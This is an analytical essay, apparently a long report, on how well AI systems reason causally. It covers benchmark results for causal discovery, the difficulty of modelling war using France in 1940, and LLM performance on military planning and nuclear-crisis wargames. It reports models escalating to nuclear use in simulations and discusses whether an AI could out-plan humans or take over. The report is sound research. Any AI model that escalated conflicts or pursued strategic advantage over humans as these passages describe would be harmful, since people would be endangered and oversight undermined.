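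This figure doesn't count what the agents could have learned from observations. The test has no hidden variables, so a regression on those observations can often identify the direct causes. When Liu and colleagues ran those regressions and credited the agents with the results, the share fell to 31%. In 65% of cases, the agent already had the evidence but had not drawn the answer from it. The agents were therefore bad at using their data as well as at choosing experiments. Most of the errors came from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

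Sonnet 4.6 did much better when the researchers supplied the data. It found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when the experiments held the other variables fixed, and in nine when the same amount of data came from experiments that let the other variables change. It apparently didn't notice that it couldn't use the second kind of data to identify causes in the same way.

Deb and colleagues also found that language models drew too many wrong arrows. In September 2026, they compared agents with the PC algorithm, followed by a simple rule for choosing experiments. The rule picks the variable with the most undirected links, changes it, and checks which of its neighbours respond:

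| Method | Arrows drawn that were right | True arrows found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC algorithm with experiments | 66.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% |
| Random graphs | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% |

The classical method found slightly more of the true arrows than Sonnet and made far fewer false claims. GPT-5.4 did no better than chance. Sonnet scored higher, at 36.1%, when it could not experiment. But Sonnet beat the classical method at the two levels with the least data, where agents started with only 15 observations. With eight systems at each level, this may be luck, but a language model would be most useful when data are this scarce.

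### Drones that come back

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on biased data. An agent designs drones by dividing protection among seven components, and it sees damage only on the drones that survive. In one group of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help enemies find the drone, so most survivors have damaged antennas. An agent that responds by strengthening the antenna makes the drones easier to find.

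The agents could send out 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design. In July 2026, the best of 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average survival rate of 68.0%, compared with 49.0% for the unchanged initial design and 78% to 85% for the best possible designs. When the researchers removed the bias from the data, average survival across the agents rose from 63.8% to 72.5%.

The best possible rate comes from the hidden equations, so it is a demanding standard. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, distinguishing a design with 68% survival from one with 80% takes about 210 drones of each, which is more than the whole budget. Trial and error alone is therefore unlikely to find the best design, so an agent needs to work out why drones are lost. The other language models that graded the reports gave any credit for this in only 5% to 7% of sessions.

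Understanding the mechanism did seem to help. Among sessions whose designs survived 75% to 85% of the time during exploration, those with the right explanation did 3.0 points better in the final test than in exploration. The others did 4.5 points worse, as you would expect if some of their earlier success had been luck.

Some agents found a good design and then abandoned it. In about 10% of sessions in the antenna scenarios, the agent tried a suitably weak antenna but submitted a stronger one. In one session, Opus 4.5 got 70% survival with antenna protection of 5 and then submitted 10. In a batch of 20 drones, chance alone typically moves the survival rate by about ten points, so the agents may have been reacting to noise.

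### Stopping early and looking for agreement

Agents in CausaLab often stopped when they could still have learned more. GPT-5-mini used about half of its allowed experiments in both successful and unsuccessful runs. In the unsuccessful runs, the final hypothesis usually contradicted data the agent had already collected.

Another problem is choosing tests that your current theory predicts will succeed. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this with a puzzle first used on people in 1960. The player learns that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and proposes other triples to work out the rule. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and be told each time that they fit. But the rule is only that the numbers increase. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits the rule but not the player's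 theory.

All eleven language model set-ups in the study tended to choose tests that fitted their current guess, and those with a weaker tendency to do this found the rule more often. The models were old by late 2026, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the rule in 73% of games without special help.

### Remedies

Researchers have tried several ways of correcting these failures without changing the model:

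| Remedy | Test and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the hypothesis against all the data before answering | CausaLab, GPT-5-mini, correct predictions | 48% | 60% |
| Show the agent everything that has happened so far | ACED-REPAIR, GPT-6 Astra, accepted answers | 41% | 56% |
| Allow 30 experiments instead of 15 | ACED-REPAIR, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted answers | 17% | 30% |
| Ask the model to look for counterexamples | Number puzzle, models that reason first, rules found | 42% | 56% |
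| Provide 125 times the budget | Causal Discovery Bench, all direct causes right | 17% | 78% |
| Limit how much data each purchase can buy | Causal Discovery Bench, all direct causes right | 21% | 64% |

ACED-REPAIR normally shows an agent only its latest result and its own notes, although the agent can also run code on the stored data. Astra improved when it was given the full history, which suggests that it had been losing track of evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol did not improve, so its failures had some other cause.

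Agents did not design better experiments when they had a larger budget. With 125 times the budget, they tested every variable, but only 15% of runs in linear systems included even one experiment that tested one variable while holding the others fixed. They mostly compensated for poor design by collecting more data, which would be expensive in a hospital.

The limit on purchases worked better for its cost. It stopped agents from spending too much on a single test, and it worked best at seven cases per purchase, close to the 6.6 that a typical test needed. The share of runs with a properly controlled experiment rose from 22% to 73%. However, someone had to know the right sample size to set the limit.

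Written instructions helped too. Liu and colleagues gave a five-step procedure to three models that never ran controlled experiments unprompted. All three then ran them and found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of systems. GPT-6 Astra reached 100% without the procedure. Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions can supply the behaviour but not the ability. That seems slightly too pessimistic, because two of the instructed models outscored two others that ran controlled experiments by habit, which scored 60% and 53%.

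Other kinds of help were less effective. Statistical tools greatly improved accuracy in Causal Discovery Bench, but in Deb and colleagues' test they lowered Sonnet's score from 31.7% to 28.0% because the model ran more calculations and fewer experiments. More reasoning did not raise GPT-5.5's score in CausalGame, which was 66.8% at the normal setting and 65.4% at the highest. Giving GPT-5-mini well-chosen experiments in CausaLab raised its correct predictions from 48% to 90% in worlds with four variables, but its graph score fell from 0.79 to 0.73.

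### People, newer models and real systems

None of these five tests includes human scores, so they can't show whether AI is worse than a human investigator. The nearest comparison comes from a simpler task without noise. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) used a machine like the blicket detector, with four objects, two of which mattered. Players chose their own tests and had to identify the two objects and say whether the machine needed both.

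When it did need both, 34 of 51 adults got everything right, compared with GPT-5 in 22 of 24 attempts. The other five models each succeeded between 1 and 15 times out of 24. On average, successful adults used 11.2 tests and GPT-5 used 10.4, while six of the best adults needed only 8.5. The task had only 32 possible explanations and a machine that never failed, so the results are weak evidence of how well people or GPT-5 would do in the greenhouse.

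The age of the models also matters. In September, the classical method beat GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, and CausaLab tested nothing newer than GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5. Astra's perfect score in November suggests that the best models can now design good experiments in linear systems where every variable is visible. But Astra still failed most of the worlds in ACED-REPAIR in October, which is stronger evidence of a remaining weakness than the older models' results.

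All of these systems are artificial, and each leaves out something that real investigators face. Causal Discovery Bench has no hidden causes, CausaLab has at most seven variables, and ACED has no measurement error or changes over time. In ACED-REPAIR, every experiment uses a fresh batch of 400 units, so a harmful test uses up one of the agent's 15 experiments but does no lasting damage.

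## What makes a war harder to model than a game?

A bad experiment in war can destroy a general's only army, whereas one in the ACED-REPAIR greenhouse does no lasting damage. This risk is only part of what makes war hard to model, but it is presumably one reason why McCluskey, in *Will an Overconfident AGI Mistakenly Expect to Conquer the World?* (2023), called causal models of war hard to test.

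### What past wars can teach

There are few comparable wars. Suppose a surprise attack raises an attacker's chance of winning from 50% to 65%. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting this effect would take about 170 wars with surprise and 170 without, even if surprise were assigned by coin flip. The historian Tony Judt, writing in The New York Review of Books, counted five major wars between France and Germany from 1800 to 1940. Adding wars between other countries gives a larger sample, but those countries differ in geography, weapons and government, and any of these could be a confounder.

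Past wars are also a biased sample, like the drones that came back. Suppose half of all potential attackers are strong and, independently, half have a good plan. Attackers with both advantages would win 90% of the time, those with one would win 60%, and those with neither would win 30%. Strength therefore adds 30 percentage points to the chance of winning. But if those with neither advantage never attack, every weak attacker in the records has a good plan, while only half of the strong ones do. Strong attackers then win 75% of recorded wars and weak ones 60%, so strength seems to add only 15 points. The records also leave out every war that deterrence prevented. No two nuclear-armed states have fought an all-out war, so there are no data on how one would go.

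Changing technology causes distribution shift. Weisiger (2025) points out in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that both sides in Ukraine have responded to drones with jamming systems and simple nets. A planner who relied on the drones' success rate from before the nets went up would expect too many hits. Old records contain nothing about the effects of an entirely new weapon.

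### Opponents who hide and adapt

In a war, the enemy hides troops, fakes movements and plants false reports, so some of a commander's data is designed to produce a wrong causal model. Collecting more data from the same sources may then make the model worse.

An opponent who adapts can also hide the effect of a good choice. Suppose an attacker can use an open road or a forest track, and the defender has one reserve force to place. An attack by road succeeds 90% of the time if the reserve is elsewhere, and one through the forest succeeds 60% of the time. Either fails if it meets the reserve. An attacker who always took the road would always meet the reserve, so both sides do best by being unpredictable. By the usual calculation in game theory, the attacker should take the road 40% of the time, and the defender should guard it 60% of the time. The success rates are then:

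- By road: 0.4 × 90% = 36%
- Through the forest: 0.6 × 60% = 36%

An analyst with records of a thousand such attacks would find that the route made no difference to the outcome, although the road is much easier. As with the thermostat, the defender's reaction to the route has cancelled its effect. To predict what would happen if the defender's reserve broke down, the analyst would need a model of how the defender had been choosing where to send it.

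Weisiger, a political scientist writing for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that because adversaries learn to be unpredictable, even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time, 64% in this example.

### The fall of France

Germany attacked France and the Low Countries on May 10, 1940, and within seven weeks it had occupied Paris and imposed an armistice. Few people had expected this. The Allies had 135 divisions against Germany's 141, nearly twice as many guns, and more tanks.

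The French commander, Maurice Gamelin, sent his best divisions into Belgium, where he expected the main German attack. Germany had originally planned to attack there, but in January some of its plans fell into Belgian hands by chance. Germany then moved its main attack south to the Ardennes, wooded hills that the French general staff thought a modern army could hardly get through. Five armoured divisions came out of the forest and met one of the weakest French armies, made up largely of elderly reservists and barely trained recruits. The French reserve had gone to Belgium, so this army had none behind it.

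Historians still dispute why France lost. Marc Bloch, a historian who served in the French army that year, blamed incompetent commanders and a bitterly divided country. Ernest May argued in *Strange Victory* (2000) that France lost because of a handful of avoidable errors, above all in intelligence. He thought Germany might well have lost if the French had foreseen the Ardennes attack. As evidence, he cited a battle in Belgium on May 13 in which French tanks briefly got the better of German ones.

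Judt objected that those were Germany's smaller, weaker tanks, and that a decisive French victory would have needed "a long chain of one-directional 'ifs'". The errors also had causes, so anyone who argues that better generals could have saved France has to explain why it had so few.

The two accounts correspond to different causal graphs. In May's, France lost because of errors that might easily not have happened. In Bloch's, the army's habits and the country's politics caused both the errors and the inability to recover from them. Both accounts fit what happened, but they predict different effects from interventions. A better intelligence office might have saved France if May was right, but not if Bloch was, because the generals couldn't have acted on its reports.

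Nobody can refight the campaign with a better intelligence office. May had archives from four countries and sixty years of other people's research, but the dispute continued. An AI that read all of it would know the arguments very well but still lack the experiment that could settle them. It could, however, start from some points of agreement. According to Judt, historians generally agree that Hitler gambled successfully against the caution of his own staff, and that France could have fought a long war with better generals.

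### A plan with eight steps

Campaign plans usually need several things to go right. If a plan has eight necessary steps, each 90% likely to succeed, and the steps are independent, its chance of success is

0.9⁸ = 43%

Real steps are seldom independent, because they often depend on the same assumption. Gamelin's plan depended on the main attack coming through Belgium. Suppose each of the eight steps succeeds 90% of the time if some shared assumption is true and 50% of the time if it is false, and the assumption has a 70% chance of being true. The plan's chance of success falls to

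0.7 × 0.9⁸ + 0.3 × 0.5⁸ = 30%

The second term is close to zero, because a plan whose steps each have a 50% chance of success almost never gets through eight of them. The planner's estimate of 90% per step may have been quite accurate if the assumption held, but the planner didn't account for the chance that the assumption was false.

A shared cause of failure can make a plan more likely to succeed than multiplying the probabilities of its steps suggests. Suppose a plan has eight steps that depend on the same assumption, and each step succeeds 90% of the time on average, with doubt about the assumption already included. For example, the assumption might be 90% likely to be true, with each step succeeding 97% of the time if it is true and 27% if it is false. The plan would then succeed about 71% of the time, compared with the 43% that multiplication gives, because the failures tend to happen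 together instead of being spread across many cases. So anyone multiplying probabilities has to check what each one already takes into account.

Fallback options help a great deal. The table gives the plan's chance of success if every step has a fallback that works 90% of the time when the first attempt fails. A fallback that depends on the shared assumption works only 50% of the time if the assumption is false:

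| Plan | Assumption certainly true | Assumption 70% likely |
|---|---|---|
| No fallbacks | 43% | 30% |
| Fallbacks that depend on the assumption | 92% | 68% |
| Fallbacks that don't depend on it | 92% | 84% |

A planner who was sure of the assumption would see no difference between the two kinds of fallback. An army in reserve near Paris would have been the better kind for France in 1940, because it could have moved towards an attack from either direction. The table leaves out the troops, fuel and time that fallbacks require.

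### How far ahead is it worth planning?

In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-range strategy. They compared this to weather forecasting, where a sophisticated model easily beats a simple one over a few days, but further ahead both do little better than the average for the season. Suppose the errors in a forecast double every day, and the forecast becomes useless after ten days, when they are about a thousand times larger. Starting with errors a tenth of the size would keep the forecast useful for only about three more days.

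Barak and Edelman therefore expected AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. They thought a human leader with AI tools for short, checkable tasks could compete with an AI that made its own long-range plans. They also cited Swedish army tests in which future heads of large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above average and future doctors scored 1.2. This evidence is weak because, as one reader pointed out in a discussion of *AI will change the world but won't take it over* on the forum LessWrong, companies also select leaders for traits such as charisma. That would lower the leaders' average intelligence even if more intelligence always helped.

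Another objection was that a planner only needs to be one step ahead of the opponent, so a slight advantage in prediction could decide a conflict. Three extra days of foresight, for example, could have been enough for the French to move troops to the Ardennes.

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues suggest in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (2026) that the advantage could even appear suddenly. They describe traps, which are moves that look attractive unless someone plans far enough ahead to see where they lead. A side that can plan that far can set traps that its opponent can't avoid. The French advance into Belgium looked sound for the first few moves and disastrous once German tanks were heading for the Channel behind it. But planning further ahead helps only if the causal model is roughly right. Gamelin's staff believed that the Ardennes would hold up an army, and planning further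 ahead with that belief would not have revealed the danger.

Weisiger accepts that an AI could plan better than people but doubts that it would win a war easily. Germany's plan in 1940 could have ended with its army cut off and surrounded if the French had understood it sooner. In Weisiger's view, an artificial general intelligence might find the best possible plan, but that plan could still fail.

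The value of a planning advantage probably depends on how often a side can use it. A planner with a 55% chance of winning one decisive battle has a 45% chance of losing the war. If the war instead consists of 101 small, independent engagements and the planner has a 55% chance of winning each, it has about an 84% chance of winning most of them. An AI would therefore gain more from slightly better decisions about thousands of supply deliveries or drone flights than from one brilliant offensive. It would also get feedback on those decisions during the war.

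### What simulation can supply

AlphaZero became better than any human at chess by playing against itself. Barak and Edelman note that a program like this can return to the same position and try a different move. Being able to retry matters most for long plans. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 194 gets through 50 steps, but a simulated army can make thousands of attempts.

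A chess program uses the real rules of chess, but a war simulator includes its builders' mistakes about war. If the French staff of 1940 had built one, they would presumably have made the Ardennes forest almost impassable. An AI that played a million games in it would have learned to leave the forest lightly guarded, and would have won most of those games.

Running a simulator more often doesn't correct this, because extra runs reduce only the sampling error, as extra hospital records did. If a simulator treats the eight-step plan's shared assumption as true when it is only 70% likely, 10,000 runs would put the plan's chance of success at 43%, give or take a point, when the right answer is 30%.

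Playing against copies of itself can also leave an AI with blind spots, because the copies share them. Researchers have beaten very strong Go programs with odd strategies that the programs had not learned to counter. Weisiger expects a military AI to have similar weaknesses at first, and an enemy would have a strong incentive to look for them.

Language models could play the people in a simulated war, but Cohen (2026) doubts in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that they would behave like people. Human players hold grudges, forget things and care about survival, and even the best-informed know far less than a language model. Cohen also says that professional wargames are usually designed to study how people reach decisions, so who wins may be the least informative part. These are Cohen's impressions, not measurements, but someone could test them by having people and models play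 the same games. Until then, an AI that trains against simulated generals may learn to beat opponents that behave like language models rather than people.

Some of a simulator's assumptions are easy to test separately. An army can time a column of vehicles driving through a forest, or count how many drones get past a jammer. It can also prefer plans that work in several simulators with different assumptions. The hardest assumptions to test are about the enemy's decisions, such as whether a government would surrender after losing its capital. An army can't test these in exercises because the people who would make the decisions are on the other side.

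### Winning without a brilliant plan

An AI that was poor at planning campaigns might still help a country win wars. Pruet and colleagues write that general technological advances and long-run changes in economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes an analysis by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which 950 cheap drones defeat a smaller force of better ones. The analysis uses a model from the First World War era. In its best-known form, a side's strength is the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number, so doubling the number of drones adds as much strength as making each one four times as effective. An AI that made factories more productive could therefore matter more than one that planned better campaigns.

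France lost despite its numbers, however, and a large force is of little use in the wrong place. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026) recommends using AI for deception as well as mass. Deceiving an enemy requires a good model of what the enemy will believe.

Cyberattacks suit AI better, because an attacker can often find out within seconds whether a break-in has worked. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay argued that an AI with no advantage in long-range planning would make short plans in areas where it was strong, such as hacking into computers. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, expects AI to make cyber operations more important in war, mainly by relieving the shortage of human experts. Weisiger thinks cyberattacks are where AI is most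 likely to outperform people by a wide margin, but notes that an AI has no reliable way into systems physically disconnected from other networks. Russia has had strong reasons to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine but has not managed to disable the country.

Breaking into a computer is also easier to test than the political effect of shutting it down. Weisiger points out that the United States did not lack military power in Afghanistan and Iraq, yet could not impose the kind of government it wanted. An AI might make this even harder, because people who suspected every conciliatory message was enemy propaganda could become more determined to resist.

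## How well do AI systems plan military operations?

Armed forces already use AI to handle information, and some have begun to use it to suggest plans. The US programme Project Maven uses software to pick out possible targets in drone footage, and NATO bought a version of the Maven system in 2025. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that by 2025 the US government was using language models to plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action. In *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 15)*, the newsletter Wargaming Weekly (2026) lists recent uses of AI in wargaming, including in NATO's Arctic wargames and at the US Marine Corps University.

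An AI system's summary of information is easier to check than its recommended plan. Elbaum and Panter imagine a staff officer who gives a language model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. Someone can check a summary of the movements against the original reports, but no report can confirm the causal claim that a recommended deterrent would make Russia hold back. A human may still make the final decision, but Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that people may come to follow such advice with little thought, which would effectively leave the AI in charge.

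### Stating the problem

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) tested twenty language models on mission analysis, the step in which a planning staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a solution. This requires more than summarising. The staff's brief covers the tasks, the limits on what the force may do, the known facts, the assumptions, the risks, and what the commander will have to find out and decide.

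Experts wrote ten scenarios about fictional crises in real places. Each came with ten to twelve documents, which were incomplete and sometimes contradicted one another. In one scenario, US forces have to protect Cuban civilians while planners separately prepare for a possible change of regime. The experts also wrote 1,257 requirements for judging the briefs. Most name something that a good brief should contain, and about one in eight names a mistake to avoid, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Each requirement has a weight, and

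score = (weight of contents included − weight of mistakes made) / total weight of contents

Suppose a scenario has three required contents, weighted 9, 5 and 2, and one possible mistake, weighted 9. A brief that includes the two heaviest contents and avoids the mistake scores 14/16, or 0.88. A brief that includes all three but makes the mistake scores 7/16, or 0.44.

The models had 3,000 words for each brief, and GPT-5.6 graded the results. The table shows eight of the twenty models:

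| Model | Requirements right | Mistakes per brief |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62% | 3.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 58% | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44% | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 5.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38% | 4.5 |

MA-Bench has only ten scenarios, so the differences between closely ranked models could easily be due to chance. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol when both used the same standard harness, but on MA-Bench it scored only two percentage points higher. We would expect this contrast if AI improves fastest where it can practise with quick feedback. However, it is weak evidence about causal modelling, because much of MA-Bench measures how completely a brief covers an expert's checklist.

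### What the briefs left out

Across the sixteen main models, the briefs included 58% of the required contents that a single document stated outright. They included 49% of those that a planner had to put together from several facts, and 33% of those that appeared in no document and had to come from the planner's own judgement. The rates also varied between parts of the brief:

| Part of the brief | Required contents included |
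|---|---|
| What the force must and must not do | 72% |
| The higher command's mission and intent | 66% |
| Risks | 46% |
| Tasks | 42% |
| Forces and resources | 41% |
| Decisions ahead, and where to watch for signs that they are due | 38% |
| What the commander needs to know before deciding | 31% |

The two weakest parts depend on anticipating consequences. To say what a commander needs to know, a planner has to foresee a decision and work out which facts would change it. In one brief on the Cuban crisis, Claude Opus 5 asked whether an aircraft carrier group would be available but didn't connect the answer to the decision it was supposed to inform.

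The brief in that scenario also had to give a causal explanation of how protecting civilians would weaken the regime's hold on power. Opus listed the regime's weak points in one section and called for releasing evidence of killings in another, but it never explained how protecting civilians would affect the regime. Missing causal links were also the most common fault when models wrote about a world without smartphones.

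Trouble with anticipation can't be the whole explanation, because risks also concern what might happen, and the models did about as well on them as on the average requirement.

At least 60% of the models' failures were plain omissions, and fewer than 2% involved incorrect or unsupported statements. More than a quarter did not fit any category. A reader who checked only the statements in a brief would therefore miss most of its faults.

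The word limit explains some of the omissions. Without it, the average score rose by 0.10, and Opus 5's score rose from 0.51 to 0.70, the highest of any model. Under the limit, the researchers had cut off the end of 27 of Opus 5's 30 briefs. But the briefs that never reached the limit were also weak on future decisions and the information those decisions would require. More reasoning didn't help much. Raising the effort setting from low to high changed five models' scores by at most 0.08, and not always upwards.

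The study's main gap is that nobody scored a human-written brief for comparison, as writing one would have taken a planning team a week or more. A real staff might score higher or lower than 62%. People presumably also find inferences harder than stated facts, so the fall from 58% to 33% doesn't by itself show a weakness specific to AI.

Four trained planners graded a sample of the AI briefs and agreed only moderately with one another. When a majority of them gave the same verdict, GPT-5.6 agreed with it 78% of the time. The planners and GPT-5.6 agreed least about the most serious mistakes, so the counts of mistakes are less certain than the counts of omissions.

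Three of the four authors, including the lead author, work at Scale AI. Rivera and colleagues list Scale AI among the companies developing military decision systems for the US government, so it has an interest in how such systems are measured. The four authors have published the documents, requirements, briefs and verdicts, which lets outsiders check the grading.

### Choosing what to do

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (March 2026) asked nine models to recommend a course of action in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. Three language models graded the answers on choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. The study combined these grades into a score from 0 to 1.

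Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.84, while three small models that could run on a laptop scored about 0.2. Li and colleagues then made the information worse:

| Information given to Claude Opus 4.6 | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.84 |
| 20% missing | 0.82 |
| 40% missing | 0.74 |
| 60% missing | 0.52 |
| 40% replaced by conflicting reports | 0.48 |

When a lot of information was missing, the models often fell back on simple comparisons, such as which side had more troops. When reports conflicted, they tended to rely on one account and ignore the other, which is worrying if an enemy plants false reports.

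But any planner would do worse if 40% of the information conflicted with the facts. Li and colleagues didn't test people or work out how well an ideal planner could do with the same reports, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 0.84 to 0.48 was due to bad reasoning.

Opus 4.6's recommendations complied with the laws of war in 92% of cases, and the weakest small model's in 31%. Most violations seemed to happen because a model had not noticed that a legal limit applied. These oversights resemble the omissions in MA-Bench, although missing a legal limit can do far more harm than giving an incomplete list.

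The two studies' scores are not comparable because WARBENCH tests decisions in local engagements, while MA-Bench tests whether a model can find everything that matters in a large pile of documents. The WARBENCH grades are also harder to trust as a measure of tactics. All three grading models were among the nine tested, and experts in military law designed the checklists. The published check of the graders' accuracy, which covered 27 scenarios, used human experts' verdicts as the standard for legal violations but not for tactical quality.

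The outcome of a real conflict shows only how the real commander's plan turned out, so the graders have to compare a model's answer with a checklist.

### Crises with an opponent

Unlike these two tests, a 2024 simulation by Rivera and colleagues included opponents that responded. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models showed some escalation. Arms races were common, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons.

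These models are now very old. The simulation also relied on another language model, GPT-3.5, to describe the consequences of each day's actions. If a country threatened its neighbour, the outcome was therefore whatever reaction GPT-3.5 generated, plus some fixed effects that the researchers had chosen.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes making an action more extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

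The rules of the game penalised concessions. Territory usually moved towards the side that had escalated more, in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. The instructions added to the pressure to escalate. In one scenario, the players read that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". The results may therefore reflect the design of the game as much as the models' own tendencies.

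The players also had to predict each other's moves, which is closer to causal modelling than winning is. On a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, Claude's predictions were within 50 points of the actual move 66% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini.

Some of the worst errors came in games with a deadline. In one, Claude had almost won by turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without acting on it, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic nuclear strikes and won. Gemini made a similar mistake in two other games. It noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal a real attack, but still predicted something milder.

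This is an example of distribution shift. GPT-5.2's earlier restraint predicted its next move well when plenty of time remained, but not when it was about to lose. A player with a good causal model would have accounted for why GPT-5.2 was holding back and whether that reason would still apply on the last turn.

### Why wargames need controlled comparisons

In September, League and Dawson (2026) got very different results in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. Their AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players set their own aims and could describe any move they liked. The countries avoided war, despite some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the countries again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. But when Red was given the explicit aim of settling the dispute on its own terms,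 the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives may cause escalation, rather than something in the models. Others blame training data, because people have written a great deal about nuclear threats and rather less about how leaders back down. League and Dawson acknowledge that they can't settle this with a few runs of each version. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways:

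| | Players choose from a list of moves | Players describe their own moves |
|---|---|---|
| Players have a set aim | Payne: nuclear use in 95% of games | League and Dawson's last version: nuclear use |
| Players set their own aims | Neither study tried this | League and Dawson's other versions: no war |

The results in the right-hand column suggest that the aim matters. A list full of nuclear options might also encourage players to use them, but we would need results for the empty cell to tell whether it does so when players set their own aims. A proper comparison would use the same models, dispute and instructions in all four cells.

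The experiment wouldn't need many games if the effect is large. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, about 16 games per cell would be enough to distinguish nuclear use in 95% of games from nuclear use in 50%. Distinguishing 95% from 80% would take about 80 per cell. AI players can play that many games, which would be hard to arrange with human players.

Payne's finding about deadlines has a similar problem. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline, and it escalated far more in the games with deadlines. Payne attributes this mainly to time pressure, but the scenarios with deadlines also described different dangers, such as an imminent nuclear attack or the overthrow of the government. Payne acknowledges that the games can't fully separate the two effects. Running each scenario both with and without a deadline would separate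 them.

The claim that nuclear threats rarely deterred anyone also needs a control. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, which included actual strikes as well as threats. But players probably took these actions when a crisis was already getting worse, so, as in the hospital, the outcomes may not reflect what the actions caused. To measure their effect, we would need to know how often opponents would have de-escalated in the same situations without them.

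Elbaum and Panter show what a controlled comparison looks like. They reran a version of the 2024 game with a small model, Mistral 7B, and changed one thing at a time, with ten runs for each version:

| Change | Average escalation score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4 |
| Ask the model to balance its aims against the risk of provoking others | 4.6 |
| Make the model's output much less random | 3.3 |
| Ask the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.8 |

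A short instruction cut the escalation score by more than half, so escalation was not a fixed disposition, at least in this model. But a lower score does not mean better planning, because Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A country that gave in to every demand would have had a very low score.

Human players would also be a useful control. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but those models are several generations old.

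### People against AI

A tournament called Mindgame may soon provide a newer comparison. Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* that US service members, government civilians and contractors will play against an AI in simulated battles with drone swarms and carrier groups. The tournament is scheduled to run from December 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027, so there are no results yet.

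Mindgame will provide little evidence about language models, because it uses one only to help the human players review their games afterwards. The AI opponent, built by a company called Strategy Robot, uses game theory to generate and compare courses of action as the battle develops. If the AI wins easily, that will be good evidence that it can out-plan these players under the simulator's rules. A fair comparison would also have to account for how much each side had practiced in the simulator, because the AI may have played far more battles in it than any officer could.

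### Would the plans work?

None of these studies tests whether a plan's causal claims would hold in a real campaign. In MA-Bench and WARBENCH, a plan scores well if it matches what experts think belongs in a good plan. This kind of scoring can show that an AI has overlooked something the experts know, but it is a poor way to find out whether the AI understands a war better than they do. In early 1940, for example, the French general staff would presumably have marked down a brief that included a warning about a major German attack through the Ardennes, where the main attack came that May.

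Wargames depend on their designers' beliefs in the same way. A model that played Payne's game perfectly might give terrible advice in a crisis where escalation united the rest of the world against the country it was advising.

Researchers could test some of the causal claims behind a plan directly by asking for predictions as well as plans. Before an exercise or a real operation, an AI and a group of staff officers could each write down what they expected every step to achieve and by when. Comparing these predictions with the results would show whether the AI or the officers had the better causal model. Predictions about plans the commander rejected would remain untested.

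## Would an AI know that its causal model was poor?

A planner with a poor causal model can still avoid disaster if it knows the model is poor, because it can wait, run a test or decline to act. Take the eight-step war plan from earlier, which had a 43% chance of success if a shared assumption was true. For a planner who gave the assumption a 70% chance, that fell to 30%. Suppose success is worth 2 points and failure costs 1, so the plan is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above one third. Planners who differ only in how sure they are of the assumption will then act differently:

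| How the planner treats the assumption | What it does | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Takes it for granted | Attacks | −0.1 |
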